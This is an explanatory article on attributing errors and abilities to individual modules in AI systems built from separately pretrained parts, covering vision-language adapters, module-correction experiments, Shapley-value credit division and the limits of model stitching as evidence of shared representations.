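# Attributing behavior in AI systems built from separately pretrained modules

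## What is a system of separately pretrained modules, and what does it mean to attribute its behavior to one of them?

Many AI systems that answer questions about pictures or recordings consist of several neural networks that engineers trained at different times, on different data, and then joined. A typical vision-language model contains a network that turns an image into lists of numbers and a language model first trained on text alone. A third network, usually much smaller, converts the image network's output into a form the language model can process. Speech models often have the same structure, with a network that processes sound instead of images.

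Each separately trained part is a module. The encoder turns the image or sound into vectors (ordered lists of numbers). The adapter, also called a projector or connector, is the small network between the encoder and the language model. The language model, called the backbone, writes the answer. A boundary is a point where one module's output becomes the next module's input.

Attributing a behavior to a module means claiming that the module accounts for it, rather than another module or a poor fit between modules. Developers need such claims to decide which network to retrain after a failure, and anyone who reuses a published encoder or language model has reason to ask which faults come with it.

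### From an image to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model built from two existing networks: CLIP, an encoder trained to match images to their captions, and Vicuna, an open language model. The group's successor model, LLaVA-1.5, has the same layout (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). A user might give either model a picture of a bar chart and ask, "By how much did exports rise from 2021 to 2022?"

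The software first resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide, for a total of 576. The encoder, a transformer with 24 layers, processes all the patches together and returns one vector of 1,024 numbers for each. Because its layers mix information across patches, each patch's vector also contains some information about the patch's surroundings.

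The adapter then maps each of these vectors to a longer one of 4,096 numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the backbone uses vectors of the same length, called word embeddings, to represent words and pieces of words. The adapter's output vectors are called visual tokens because they represent image patches but the backbone processes them as if they were words. The system places the 576 visual tokens in one sequence with the word embeddings of the question. The backbone passes the sequence through its 32 layers, computes a probability for every possible next word piece, adds one piece to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

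In symbols:

y = L([A(E(x)); t])

Here x is the image and E is the encoder, so E(x) is a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns. A is the adapter, and A(E(x)) has 576 rows and 4,096 columns. The question t is a table of n word embeddings, each with 4,096 numbers. The semicolon joins the two tables into one sequence of 576 + n vectors. L is the backbone, including the loop that generates the text, and y is the answer. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) write the same composition more formally and count 21 million parameters in LLaVA's adapter, about 0.3 percent of the system's total.

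In this formula, the image reaches the backbone L only through A(E(x)), while the question reaches it directly. If the visual tokens lack the height of a bar, L can still give a fluent answer with a number based on the wording of the question and what it learned in training, and nothing in the answer will show that the number is a guess.

### Kinds of adapter

A linear map or a small multilayer perceptron (a network of two or three fully connected layers) converts each patch vector separately, so the number of vectors stays the same, as in LLaVA. A patch merger combines neighboring patches into one token. The merger in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, combines four at a time. A resampler uses a fixed set of trained query vectors to collect information from all the patches, so the number of visual tokens does not depend on the image. With cross-attention, extra layers inside the language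 model let the text positions draw on the image vectors directly, and the image vectors never enter the word sequence. Flamingo, an early vision-language model, works this way, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes. The formula above does not fit such a system, because the boundary between image and text recurs at many depths of the backbone.

Li and colleagues give the dimensions for three open models. The last column gives the ratio of numbers leaving the adapter to numbers entering it.

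| Model | Encoder output | Visual tokens | Adapter parameters | Numbers out per number in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (perceptron) | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 21 million | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (patch merger) | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 45 million | 0.7 |
| Idefics2 (resampler) | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 743 million | 0.4 |

Compression makes the loss of detail more likely, but a ratio of 4 does not rule it out, because a perceptron can map two different inputs to nearly the same output. The order of operations also matters. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called pixel shuffle, which several InternVL models use. It stacks the numbers of neighboring patches into one longer vector and discards nothing, so any loss has to happen in the perceptron that follows. What trained adapters do with the information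 has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the architecture alone.

### Training stages and why freezing matters

Developers usually train the adapter first and larger parts of the system afterwards. In the first stage of LLaVA's training, Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and the backbone, Vicuna, frozen at their pretrained weights. They trained only the adapter, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions, so that its visual tokens would lead Vicuna to produce the right captions. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the adapter and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. LLaVA-1.5 kept this scheme, with 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second.

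A frozen module has the same weights as its published original. A researcher can give the original the same task on its own, and any difference between the two cannot come from altered weights. Once joint training has updated a module, the comparison no longer rules out that explanation. LLaVA's training left the encoder unchanged but updated the backbone, Vicuna. If LLaVA gets a subtraction wrong that the original Vicuna gets right, the visual tokens may have caused the error, or the second training stage may have damaged Vicuna's arithmetic.

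Qwen2.5-VL offers even less to compare, because later training changed all three of its parts. According to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), its developers left the encoder, the adapter and the backbone unfrozen after the encoder's own pretraining.

Researchers who want clean comparisons therefore often build their own systems. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) combined three encoders with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained only the adapter in each of the nine pairs. Systems with the same language model use identical copies of it, so any difference between them must come from the encoder or its adapter. The systems with CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images with text, averaged 6.8 out of 10 for caption quality, while those with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, averaged 4.4. Krojer and colleagues think the likely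 reason is DINOv2's lack of language supervision.

The nine systems that allow such control are easier to take apart than the ones people use, but they perform worse. They averaged 6.0, while Qwen2-VL-7B, an off-the-shelf model, scored 8.5 on the same scale.

Freezing a module fixes its weights but not its inputs, so its behavior may still change. A visual token can be any point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a frozen backbone may respond to it in ways that no sequence of real words would bring out.

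### Which current models still have separate modules

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes joining pretrained language models to independently pretrained encoders as a prevailing method, and reports a growing shift away from it. In this older method, usually called late fusion, vision is added to a language model that has already finished its text training. In early fusion, or native multimodal pretraining, the model trains on text and images together from the start.

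Models available in late 2026 cover nearly every arrangement. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists Muse Glimmer 30B as a model with a frozen pretrained encoder and Qwen3-VL as one whose developers kept updating the pretrained encoder. InternVL3.5 pairs an encoder of the InternViT family with a Qwen3 backbone, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its developer, Kimi, has an encoder that was trained from scratch together with the backbone. Gemma 4 and Inkling have no encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the backbone. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder with 292 million parameters. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) convert images and audio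 into discrete tokens, which work like extra entries in the vocabulary and are learned in continued training of a text model.

A model described as "native" can still have a vision encoder. Qwen3.5, for example, was trained natively on mixed text, images and video and has one, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes. Early fusion can also involve a pretrained part. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) attached a pretrained encoder even in runs that mixed images and text from the first step, and they note that popular open-weight models use pretrained encoders too. These labels are therefore less useful for attribution than knowing which parts of a model existed before the others and whether those parts have changed since.

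The trend may leave fewer systems with separable parts. Brown and colleagues trained models with backbones of up to 6.4 billion parameters and found that, for the same total computing budget, an encoder trained from scratch with the backbone did as well as a pretrained one. They recommend training such models end to end. Most attribution experiments concern open-weight systems of roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters built in the older way, and their results do not automatically apply to a model like Kimi K3.

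### Four meanings of "which part did it?"

Suppose the chart shows exports of 38 in 2021 and 45 in 2022, an increase of 7. A system with a patch merger like Qwen2.5-VL's answers 12 instead, because it misreads the 2021 bar as 33. Asking which part was responsible for the error can mean at least four things.

Attributing behavior to a module can mean identifying where the needed information was lost (the question of loss). A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the bar's height from the vectors at each boundary between modules. If the probe recovers 38 from the encoder's output but fails on the visual tokens, that suggests the adapter lost the information. Each visual token in this system covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the merger may have preserved that the bar ends somewhere in that square but not its exact height. Li and colleagues report a real case in which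 LLaVA wrongly answered "18" when asked for the fifth number in a photograph. They trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the visual tokens, and it did badly on several of the patches that mattered for the answer. This is consistent with a loss in the adapter, although another network might still be able to use a detail that this one failed to rebuild.

A different question, that of effect, is which modules change the output when they are altered. Here all three do, because every module that passes the signal along a chain affects the result. The answer of 12 will probably change if a researcher copies in the encoder's vectors from a chart with a taller 2021 bar, scrambles the adapter, or disables the parts of the backbone that carry the bar's height to the answer. Such an experiment is informative when the change is narrow and the researcher can predict its effect,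 for example that a bar of 40 should change the answer to 5.

The question of repair is which part, if improved, would remove the failure. An encoder that takes pictures at twice the resolution on each side might be enough, because each visual token would then cover a quarter of the former area, and the height of the bar could survive an unchanged adapter. An adapter that does not merge patches might also work. So a failure can have more than one repair, and the easiest need not be in the part where the information was lost. Improving a module on its own test also need not improve the system. When Brown and colleagues pretrained an encoder for longer, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 80.4 to 84.4 percent, but the complete system answered questions about images best with the encoder that had trained for the shortest time.

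The last meaning is origin, which applies more to abilities than to mistakes. The system in the example misread a bar but correctly subtracted 33 from 45 to get 12. If the original backbone could already subtract numbers typed as text before anyone connected it to images, the ability most likely came from its text pretraining. Liew and colleagues offer a way to quantify such contributions. In experiments mostly on a 300-million-parameter model, they estimated how much earlier training on text reduced later prediction error on other material. One text token was worth about 1.34 tokens of documents that mix text and images, but only about 0.013 tokens of image captions. Because the contribution of text pretraining can vary this much between tasks, a claim about origin has to name the ability it is about. In a model trained on everything together from the start, no module has its own pretraining,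 so an ability's origin can't be traced to a particular module.

For the misread chart, the adapter lost the information, all three modules affect the output, a better encoder would repair the error, and the subtraction came from the backbone. These statements are compatible, so two people who blame different modules for the error may both be right if one means the module that lost the information and the other means the module whose improvement would repair the error.

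Comparing finished products settles none of the four. In 2023 LLaVA did better than a rival, InstructBLIP, in free conversation about images but worse on tests that call for short answers. The two differed in both their adapters and their training data, and Liu and colleagues wrote that the root cause remained "elusive". They then changed LLaVA one step at a time and measured its score after each change on MME, a test of yes/no questions about images. Adding a set of short question-and-answer examples to the training data raised the score from 809.6 to 1,197.0. Adding an instruction about the answer format raised it to 1,323.8. Replacing the linear adapter with a two-layer perceptron added only about 31 points more. Most of the weakness had come from the joint training data, which belongs to no single module, although the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes.

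## Why is blame hard to assign when several modules are imperfect?

In the chart example, one module lost a detail and the others worked correctly. In real systems, the encoder, the adapter and the backbone usually all make mistakes, often on the same question. Improving one module may therefore have no visible effect until somebody improves another, and it may even lower the system's score.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using a 2015 system that captions photographs. Its developers trained three modules separately. A visual detector takes the image and returns words from a vocabulary of 1,000, each with a confidence score. A language model, much simpler than today's, turns those words into sentences without access to the image and passes on the 500 most likely. A reranker then compares these sentences with the image and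 picks one as the caption.

### Partial, entangled and non-monotonic errors

The modules of the captioning system are nearly always partly right, so there is no single broken part to look for. The detector may list most of the objects in a picture but add one that is not there, and a caption can be accurate but leave out what matters. Older methods for diagnosing faulty machines assume that each component either works or is broken, which is rarely true of these modules.

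The modules are also entangled, meaning that the quality of one module's output depends on the others. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. A better decision by any one of the three would probably have kept the blender out of the caption, and Nushi and colleagues see no way to separate the modules' shares of the error.

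Another picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed a computer among the objects. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a module makes the system worse. This can also happen when developers have tuned a later module to suppress an earlier module's usual mistakes, because the tuning no longer fits once those mistakes are gone.

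### An experiment with human corrections

Because inspecting the failures could not show which module was to blame, Nushi and colleagues measured how a better version of each module would affect the system. Building better versions would have taken a lot of engineering, so they paid crowdworkers to correct the existing modules' outputs instead.

The researchers took 1,000 images from MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset, and had workers rate the system's captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or a 5. Workers then corrected the output of individual modules. For the detector, they added and removed objects and activities. For the language model, they marked sentences that made no sense or were not fluent, without seeing the image, and the researchers deleted those sentences. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The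 researchers fed each corrected output back into the system, ran the later modules as before and had workers rate the new captions. Correcting and rating everything cost at most $1,850.

| Module corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
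| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The experiment showed that improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had assumed. This does not mean that the reranker made most of the mistakes. As the last module, it determines the caption directly, and a good choice among ten sentences can hide earlier errors. A correction to the detector still has to pass through the language model. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1 percent, while correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1 percent. The drop was seven images and could be noise, but some captions show how a correction can make the result worse. Given a corrected activity, the language model produced phrases like "A woman holding an office". The experiment answers the previous section's question about repair but leaves its question about loss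 mostly open.

The corrections also differed in strength. Workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but could not write better ones, which may explain part of the small gain from correcting that module. The reranker's correction came close to a perfect choice, but it was also limited, because for 19.2 percent of the images most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. Nushi and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't always build flawless modules, and they suggest testing partial corrections as well.

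The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. The modules can look almost independent on average, even though the blender and the teddy bear suggest otherwise, because two kinds of caption can cancel in the total. A caption that any one of several corrections would repair counts toward several of the separate gains, while a caption that needs two corrections counts toward none.

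### Outputs that nobody can edit

This method works only if people can read and change what passes between the modules. A worker can delete "computer" from a list of words, but LLaVA's adapter passes on about 2.4 million numbers per image, and no worker could tell which ones to change to correct the height of a bar.

For systems of this kind, Nushi and colleagues suggest moving the boundaries to points where people can analyze the data. In a vision-language model, one could treat the encoder and the adapter as a single unit and replace its output with a correct written description of the image. This would show what the backbone can do with that description, but it would not separate the encoder's errors from the adapter's. The backbone may also process words differently from visual tokens.

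The alternative is to build the system with a different module and compare scores. But an adapter trained for one encoder does not fit the vectors of another, so a new encoder normally comes with a newly trained adapter, and the comparison changes two modules at once. By contrast, a corrected list fits into the captioning system without further changes because its modules exchange words.

### Dividing a joint gain

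Suppose that a developer has solved these practical problems and measured four versions of a system on 100 questions. The numbers are invented.

| | Current encoder | Better encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Current language model | 60 correct | 62 correct |
| Better language model | 63 correct | 80 correct |

If the developer installs the better encoder first, it adds 2 points, and the better language model then adds 18. In the opposite order, the language model adds 3 points and the encoder adds 17. The encoder's share of the credit is therefore either 2 points or 17, depending only on the order of installation.

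A common solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. It averages a participant's contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula for p participants and applies it to the different kinds of input that a model receives:

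φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain participant j, val(S) is the score that group S achieves, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before j. With two modules there are two orders, and both fractions equal one half:

- Encoder: ½ (62 − 60) + ½ (80 − 63) = 9.5
- Language model: ½ (63 − 60) + ½ (80 − 62) = 10.5
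- Interaction: 80 − 62 − 63 + 60 = 15

The Shapley values do not depend on the order, and they add up to the total gain of 20 points. The interaction is the 15 points that remain after subtracting the separate effects of 2 and 3 points from that gain.

If neither improvement spoils an answer that was already right, then 2 questions need only the better encoder, 3 need only the better language model, 15 need both, and 20 stay wrong in every version. Each module's Shapley value is the number of questions its improvement fixes alone plus half of the 15. The equal split is a convention. Neither improvement fixes any of those 15 questions by itself, so no measurement could show that the encoder deserves half of them rather than a third.

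The average also does not show how much of a module's gain depends on improving the other module. A system that scored 60, 69.5, 70.5 and 80 would have the same Shapley values but no interaction. A developer who could replace only the encoder would gain 9.5 points with that system and 2 points with the one in the table, so the developer needs all four scores to decide what to improve. Even these scores show only net changes, because a rise from 60 to 62 could mean that 2 wrong answers became right, or that 10 became right and 8 right answers became wrong.

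### How large interactions are in practice

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in a system of two language models, where the first had to find a task in a table with 200 entries and the second had to solve it. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the system answered no question correctly, and replacing either model alone did not help. The system answered every question correctly when Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the task and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved it. Almost any method that tests one replacement at a time would have missed this combination.

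Chen and colleagues built these questions artificially, though, and consider such cases the exception. In their experience, improving one module while keeping the others fixed often improves the whole system. They based a method for choosing models on that assumption, and on six tasks it scored 5 to 70 points higher than using the best single model in every role.

Measuring interactions fully requires testing every combination of old and new parts, which means eight systems for three modules and double the number for each additional module. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this for five optional parts of a language-model agent: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. All 32 combinations were easy to assemble because these parts are prompts and tools, not pretrained modules. Liu tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions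 that require several facts, scored from 0 to 1. Tools had a Shapley value of 0.177, while planning had a value of −0.029, meaning that adding it lowered the score on average.

The sum of the separate effects explained about 92 percent of the variation among Liu's 32 combinations, which supports Chen and colleagues' view that interactions are often modest. But the separate effects changed with the model. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Liu measured the larger model only once per combination, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

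### Blame for a single wrong answer

Shapley values divide an average gain, so investigating one particular failure requires a different rule. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose one for teams of language-model agents. They call a mistake decisive if the team would have succeeded once that mistake was corrected and the later steps were adjusted to be correct as well. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest.

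Under this rule, the encoder would take all the blame for the 15 questions that need both improvements. Correct vectors followed by correct reasoning would give the right answer, but correct reasoning alone could not make up for details missing from the vectors. If the rule instead corrected one module and left the later ones as they were, neither module would be to blame, since neither correction alone would change the answer.

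Human judges still need a convention for assigning blame. The three experts who labeled failures for Zhang, Yin and their colleagues were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several agents can be validly blamed for the same failure. Experts working independently in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) still often agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step where the failure began. However, they had readable logs of what each agent did, which the vectors inside a vision-language model do not provide.

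### What counts as a better module

All of these calculations compare the current system with an improved one, so the result depends on which improvement the developer considers. Suppose a stronger encoder becomes available, and the system using it answers 70 questions correctly with the current language model and 84 with the better one. The encoder's Shapley value is now ½ (70 − 60) + ½ (84 − 63) = 15.5, and the language model's is ½ (63 − 60) + ½ (84 − 70) = 8.5. The larger share has moved from the language model to the encoder, although the current system and its mistakes have not changed.

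Blame also depends on how we measure a module's errors. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a self-driving system in which one network estimates distances from a pair of camera images and others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The distance network works with disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images, which is large for near objects and small for distant ones. A new version reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained the car detector on the new estimates, and its average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

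The researchers had trained the old distance network to minimize errors in depth and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. The new network was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. It was therefore less useful to the module that depended on it, even though it did better on the measure the researchers had chosen for it. The encoder from Brown and colleagues that improved on ImageNet but not inside the complete system may be a similar case.

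Retraining therefore does not guarantee that a better module helps. To explain why, Wu and colleagues split the later module's excess error into three parts:

R(w, v) − R* = [R(w†, v) − R*] + [R(w‡, v) − R(w†, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(w‡, v)]

R is the average error, v is the earlier module and w is the later module as trained. R* is the lowest error that any system could reach. The module w† is the best possible later module for v's outputs, and w‡ is the best one of the chosen type, such as a linear map. The first bracket is the error that no later module could remove, given v's outputs. The second comes from the limits of the chosen type of module, and the third from imperfect training or too little data. Improving v can reduce its own error and still increase any of the three. In a vision-language model with a frozen backbone, the first bracket covers error from an encoder that omits a detail,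 the second from an adapter too simple to pass the detail on, and the third from an adapter that needed more training.

The pedestrian detector shows why the distinction is useful. One version's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new distance network, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor estimates for distant pedestrians had disturbed the detector's training. When they removed pedestrians beyond 20 meters from the training data, the new network gave the better result, 34.20 against 30.53 for the old one. The new estimates had contained useful information that the detector did not learn to use when distant pedestrians were in its training data.

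### Better perception in frontier models

Similar problems occur in much stronger systems. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore three virtual rooms and then answer questions about the layout. The models received either images or short text descriptions of the same rooms. GPT-5.2 scored 72.0 percent with text and 46.0 percent with images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.5 and 57.3 percent. The researchers also asked both models to write down a map as they explored. With images, the maps were especially poor at recording which way objects faced. When the researchers supplied the true map, both models answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly.

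Better perception, which these results seem to call for, does not always improve task accuracy. *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, a 2026 study, tested this on three frontier models by adding a pipeline of sub-agents for perception and an external map. The maps improved reliably in all three models, but task accuracy rose, stayed about the same or fell depending on the model. Only models above a certain level of capability benefited.

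The study traces the difference to coverage, the share of the objects in the rooms that end up on the map. Coverage depends on where a model explores, and a precise record of the objects it has seen does not help with questions about the ones it has missed. The pipeline adds parts around each model without changing its internal modules, so the result does not show whether an encoder, an adapter or a backbone was at fault. It does show that the benefit of better perception depended on the model using it, as the benefit of the better encoder did in the invented example.

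## What does it prove when two separately trained networks can be stitched together?

A better module helps only if the next module can use its output. Researchers test this directly with model stitching. They join the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another with a small trained map, then measure how well the hybrid performs. The first stage of LLaVA's training is almost the same, with the adapter as the trained map between CLIP and Vicuna. If successful stitching proved that two networks shared representations, a working LLaVA would be evidence that CLIP and Vicuna represent the same things.

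### How stitching works

Call the two trained networks f and g. For an input x, the stitched network computes

h(x) = g>j( T( f≤i(x) ) )

Here f≤i stands for the first i layers of the source network f, and g>j for the layers after layer j in the receiver network g. Both networks stay frozen, and researchers train only the stitch layer T, which converts the source's vectors into inputs for the receiver.

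Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss in performance that remains with the best possible stitch layer:

penalty = min over T of Error(g>j ∘ T ∘ f≤i) − Error(g)

If g misclassifies 5 percent of images and the best stitched network misclassifies 8 percent, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means the source's early layers work at least as well for the receiver as its own did. Nobody can search every possible T, so researchers train one on some images and measure the stitched network's error on others.

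The stitch layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the whole task by itself. Most studies use an affine map, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. To check that their stitch layers were weak enough, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the source. The stitching penalty was high, especially when they cut the networks at late layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes using a random source to measure how much unwanted learning a stitch layer does.

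### The case for similar representations

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier.

Two groups independently extended the method in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched together pairs of image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. A single affine map often kept performance close to the original. In their worst case, a cut after the first layer of a 20-layer network, the stitched network still reached 80 percent of the receiver's accuracy.

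Bansal and colleagues got similar results with networks that differed more. When they stitched classifiers trained with labels to networks that had learned their features from unlabeled images, the penalty was at most about 5 points. They also improved a network trained on 10,000 images by stitching in the early layers of one trained on 25,000. They took these results as evidence for the "Anna Karenina" picture of training, in which successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. The alternative they considered was the "snowflakes" picture, in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals.

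The argument is that the stitch layer is too simple to do the task, so the information must come from the source. The receiver is frozen, so it can use that information only in a form close to the one it learned. A low penalty therefore means that the two networks hold similar information in similar form. The assumption about the receiver is the weak point, because a frozen network may also give correct answers for vectors that mean something quite different from its own.

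### Stitching layers and networks that should not match

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only layers at the same position in both networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried all combinations of blocks across 256 ordered pairs of networks, drawn from 16 small image classifiers. They found that a late layer of the source could be stitched with high accuracy into almost any earlier point in the receiver, so the receiver's middle layers processed vectors that had already passed through equivalent layers in the source. They had expected each layer to match one or two layers at about the same depth.

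Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The networks might preserve more detail through their layers than people assume, or the stitch layer might be "hacking" the receiver with unusual vectors that happen to produce the right class. To test the second idea, they measured how far the stitched vectors were from the ones the receiver normally gets. The distances were usually larger than for a stitch layer trained to match the normal vectors, but not by enough to show whether the stitch layer was hacking the receiver.

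Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference by controlling which information each network used. They colored the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can classify such images by shape or by color. They trained one network to classify digits on random backgrounds, so that it relied on shape, and another to name the background color behind random digits, so that it relied on color. They then trained a stitch layer on the images where color and digit matched. The hybrid with the color network as the source and the shape network as the receiver was more accurate than the unstitched shape network at every layer they tried.

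Smith and colleagues then removed the digits, because the color network may have passed on the digit's shape even though it didn't need it to identify colors. They trained a source on plain colored squares and stitched it into a network trained only on gray digits, using the plain squares to train and test the stitch layer. The receiver scored 99.0 percent on its own digits. The hybrid scored 100 percent on the colors at every layer, with the receiver's output for "0" standing for red and its output for "1" standing for green.

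Stitching can work even when the source is not a network. The researchers picked ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. A stitch layer could connect these clusters of noise to a digit classifier at full accuracy. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy on the noise was only about 4 to 5 percent at the two earliest cuts, but it reached 97 percent at the next cut and 100 percent after that, compared with the network's 76 percent on real photographs.

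Some of these experiments are less surprising than others. Smith and colleagues also stitched a network trained on photographs into one trained to recognize bird songs, and the hybrid classified ten kinds of photograph with 88.4 percent accuracy when they cut just before the last layer. With that cut, the receiver is only a linear classifier. A linear stitch layer followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so this result mainly shows that the source had separated the photographs well. The experiments without digits and with noise also depart from the original method, because the stitch layer learns a different task from the receiver's. The first color experiment does not have this problem, since both networks could solve the task used to train the stitch layer.

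### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeded mostly because the source's vectors formed well-separated clusters, one for each class. The stitch layer then only has to move each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class. In the simplest case, where a layer's output is a single vector, this means finding a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

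W μ(c) + b = ν(c) for each class c = 1, …, 10

Here μ(c) is the center of the source's cluster for class c, and ν(c) is any point that the receiver labels as c. With ten randomly placed centers in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the equations practically always have an exact solution. They don't depend on why the source put an input in a particular cluster, so the source could have grouped inputs by shape, by color or at random. If a cluster is tight enough, its individual vectors also land near ν(c). Stitch layers in image networks often apply the same map at every position in the image, which gives them less freedom, but they don't need to map to an exact point either.

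Two further experiments fit this explanation. Accuracy dropped when Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters so that they overlapped more. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an "8". The stitching still worked, particularly at the later layers, although the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

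The same study casts doubt on the use of stitching to rank networks. Putting the color network's early layers into the shape network raised accuracy, which by the earlier reasoning would mean the color network had the better representation. But at some layers, putting the shape network's early layers into the color network also raised accuracy. The shape network even improved when the researchers stitched it to itself, so the stitch layer itself must have produced some of the gain.

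### Vectors the receiver never normally gets

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found more direct evidence for the "hacking" idea. They first tested a minimal requirement, that every layer in a network should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched the layers of each network to one another. When they trained the stitch layer to give correct classifications, the highest-scoring match for a layer was the layer itself only 63.75 percent of the time in the convolutional networks and 24.17 percent in the transformers.

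Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the vectors that normally occur there from those that unrelated images produce. In most cases the detector could separate the stitched vectors almost completely from normal ones, even though the hybrid's accuracy remained excellent. Some layers received abnormal vectors even when they were stitched to themselves. The stitch layer started out passing the vectors on unchanged, but training for accuracy moved it away from that solution.

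So a receiver can classify correctly from vectors unlike any it saw in training. The same may be true of a frozen backbone that processes visual tokens.

### Stricter forms of stitching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which ignores the task. The researcher shows both networks the same images and chooses T to make the source's vectors as close as possible to the receiver's own:

minimize, on average over images x, the distance between T(f≤i(x)) and g≤j(x)

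This leaves no reason to produce abnormal vectors, and the method matched each layer to itself every time. It was less reliable between networks trained from different random weights. When they scored each match by the hybrid's accuracy, direct matching found the corresponding layer 66 percent of the time in convolutional networks but only 12 percent in transformers, the type of network used in most encoders and language models. Direct matching can also be too strict, because it gives equal weight to all differences between vectors, including those that don't affect the receiver's later layers. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching ruined performance at several layers where training on the task worked.

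Ordinary stitching tests only whether the receiver can do its task with the source's vectors, which Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) call forward compatibility. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* adds a backward requirement that if the source represents two inputs identically at the cut, the receiver should also treat them alike, both on its own and as part of the hybrid. For example, a network that registers only color gives the same vectors for a 3 on a red background and an 8 on a red background, but a digit classifier treats them differently, so the two networks fail this requirement.

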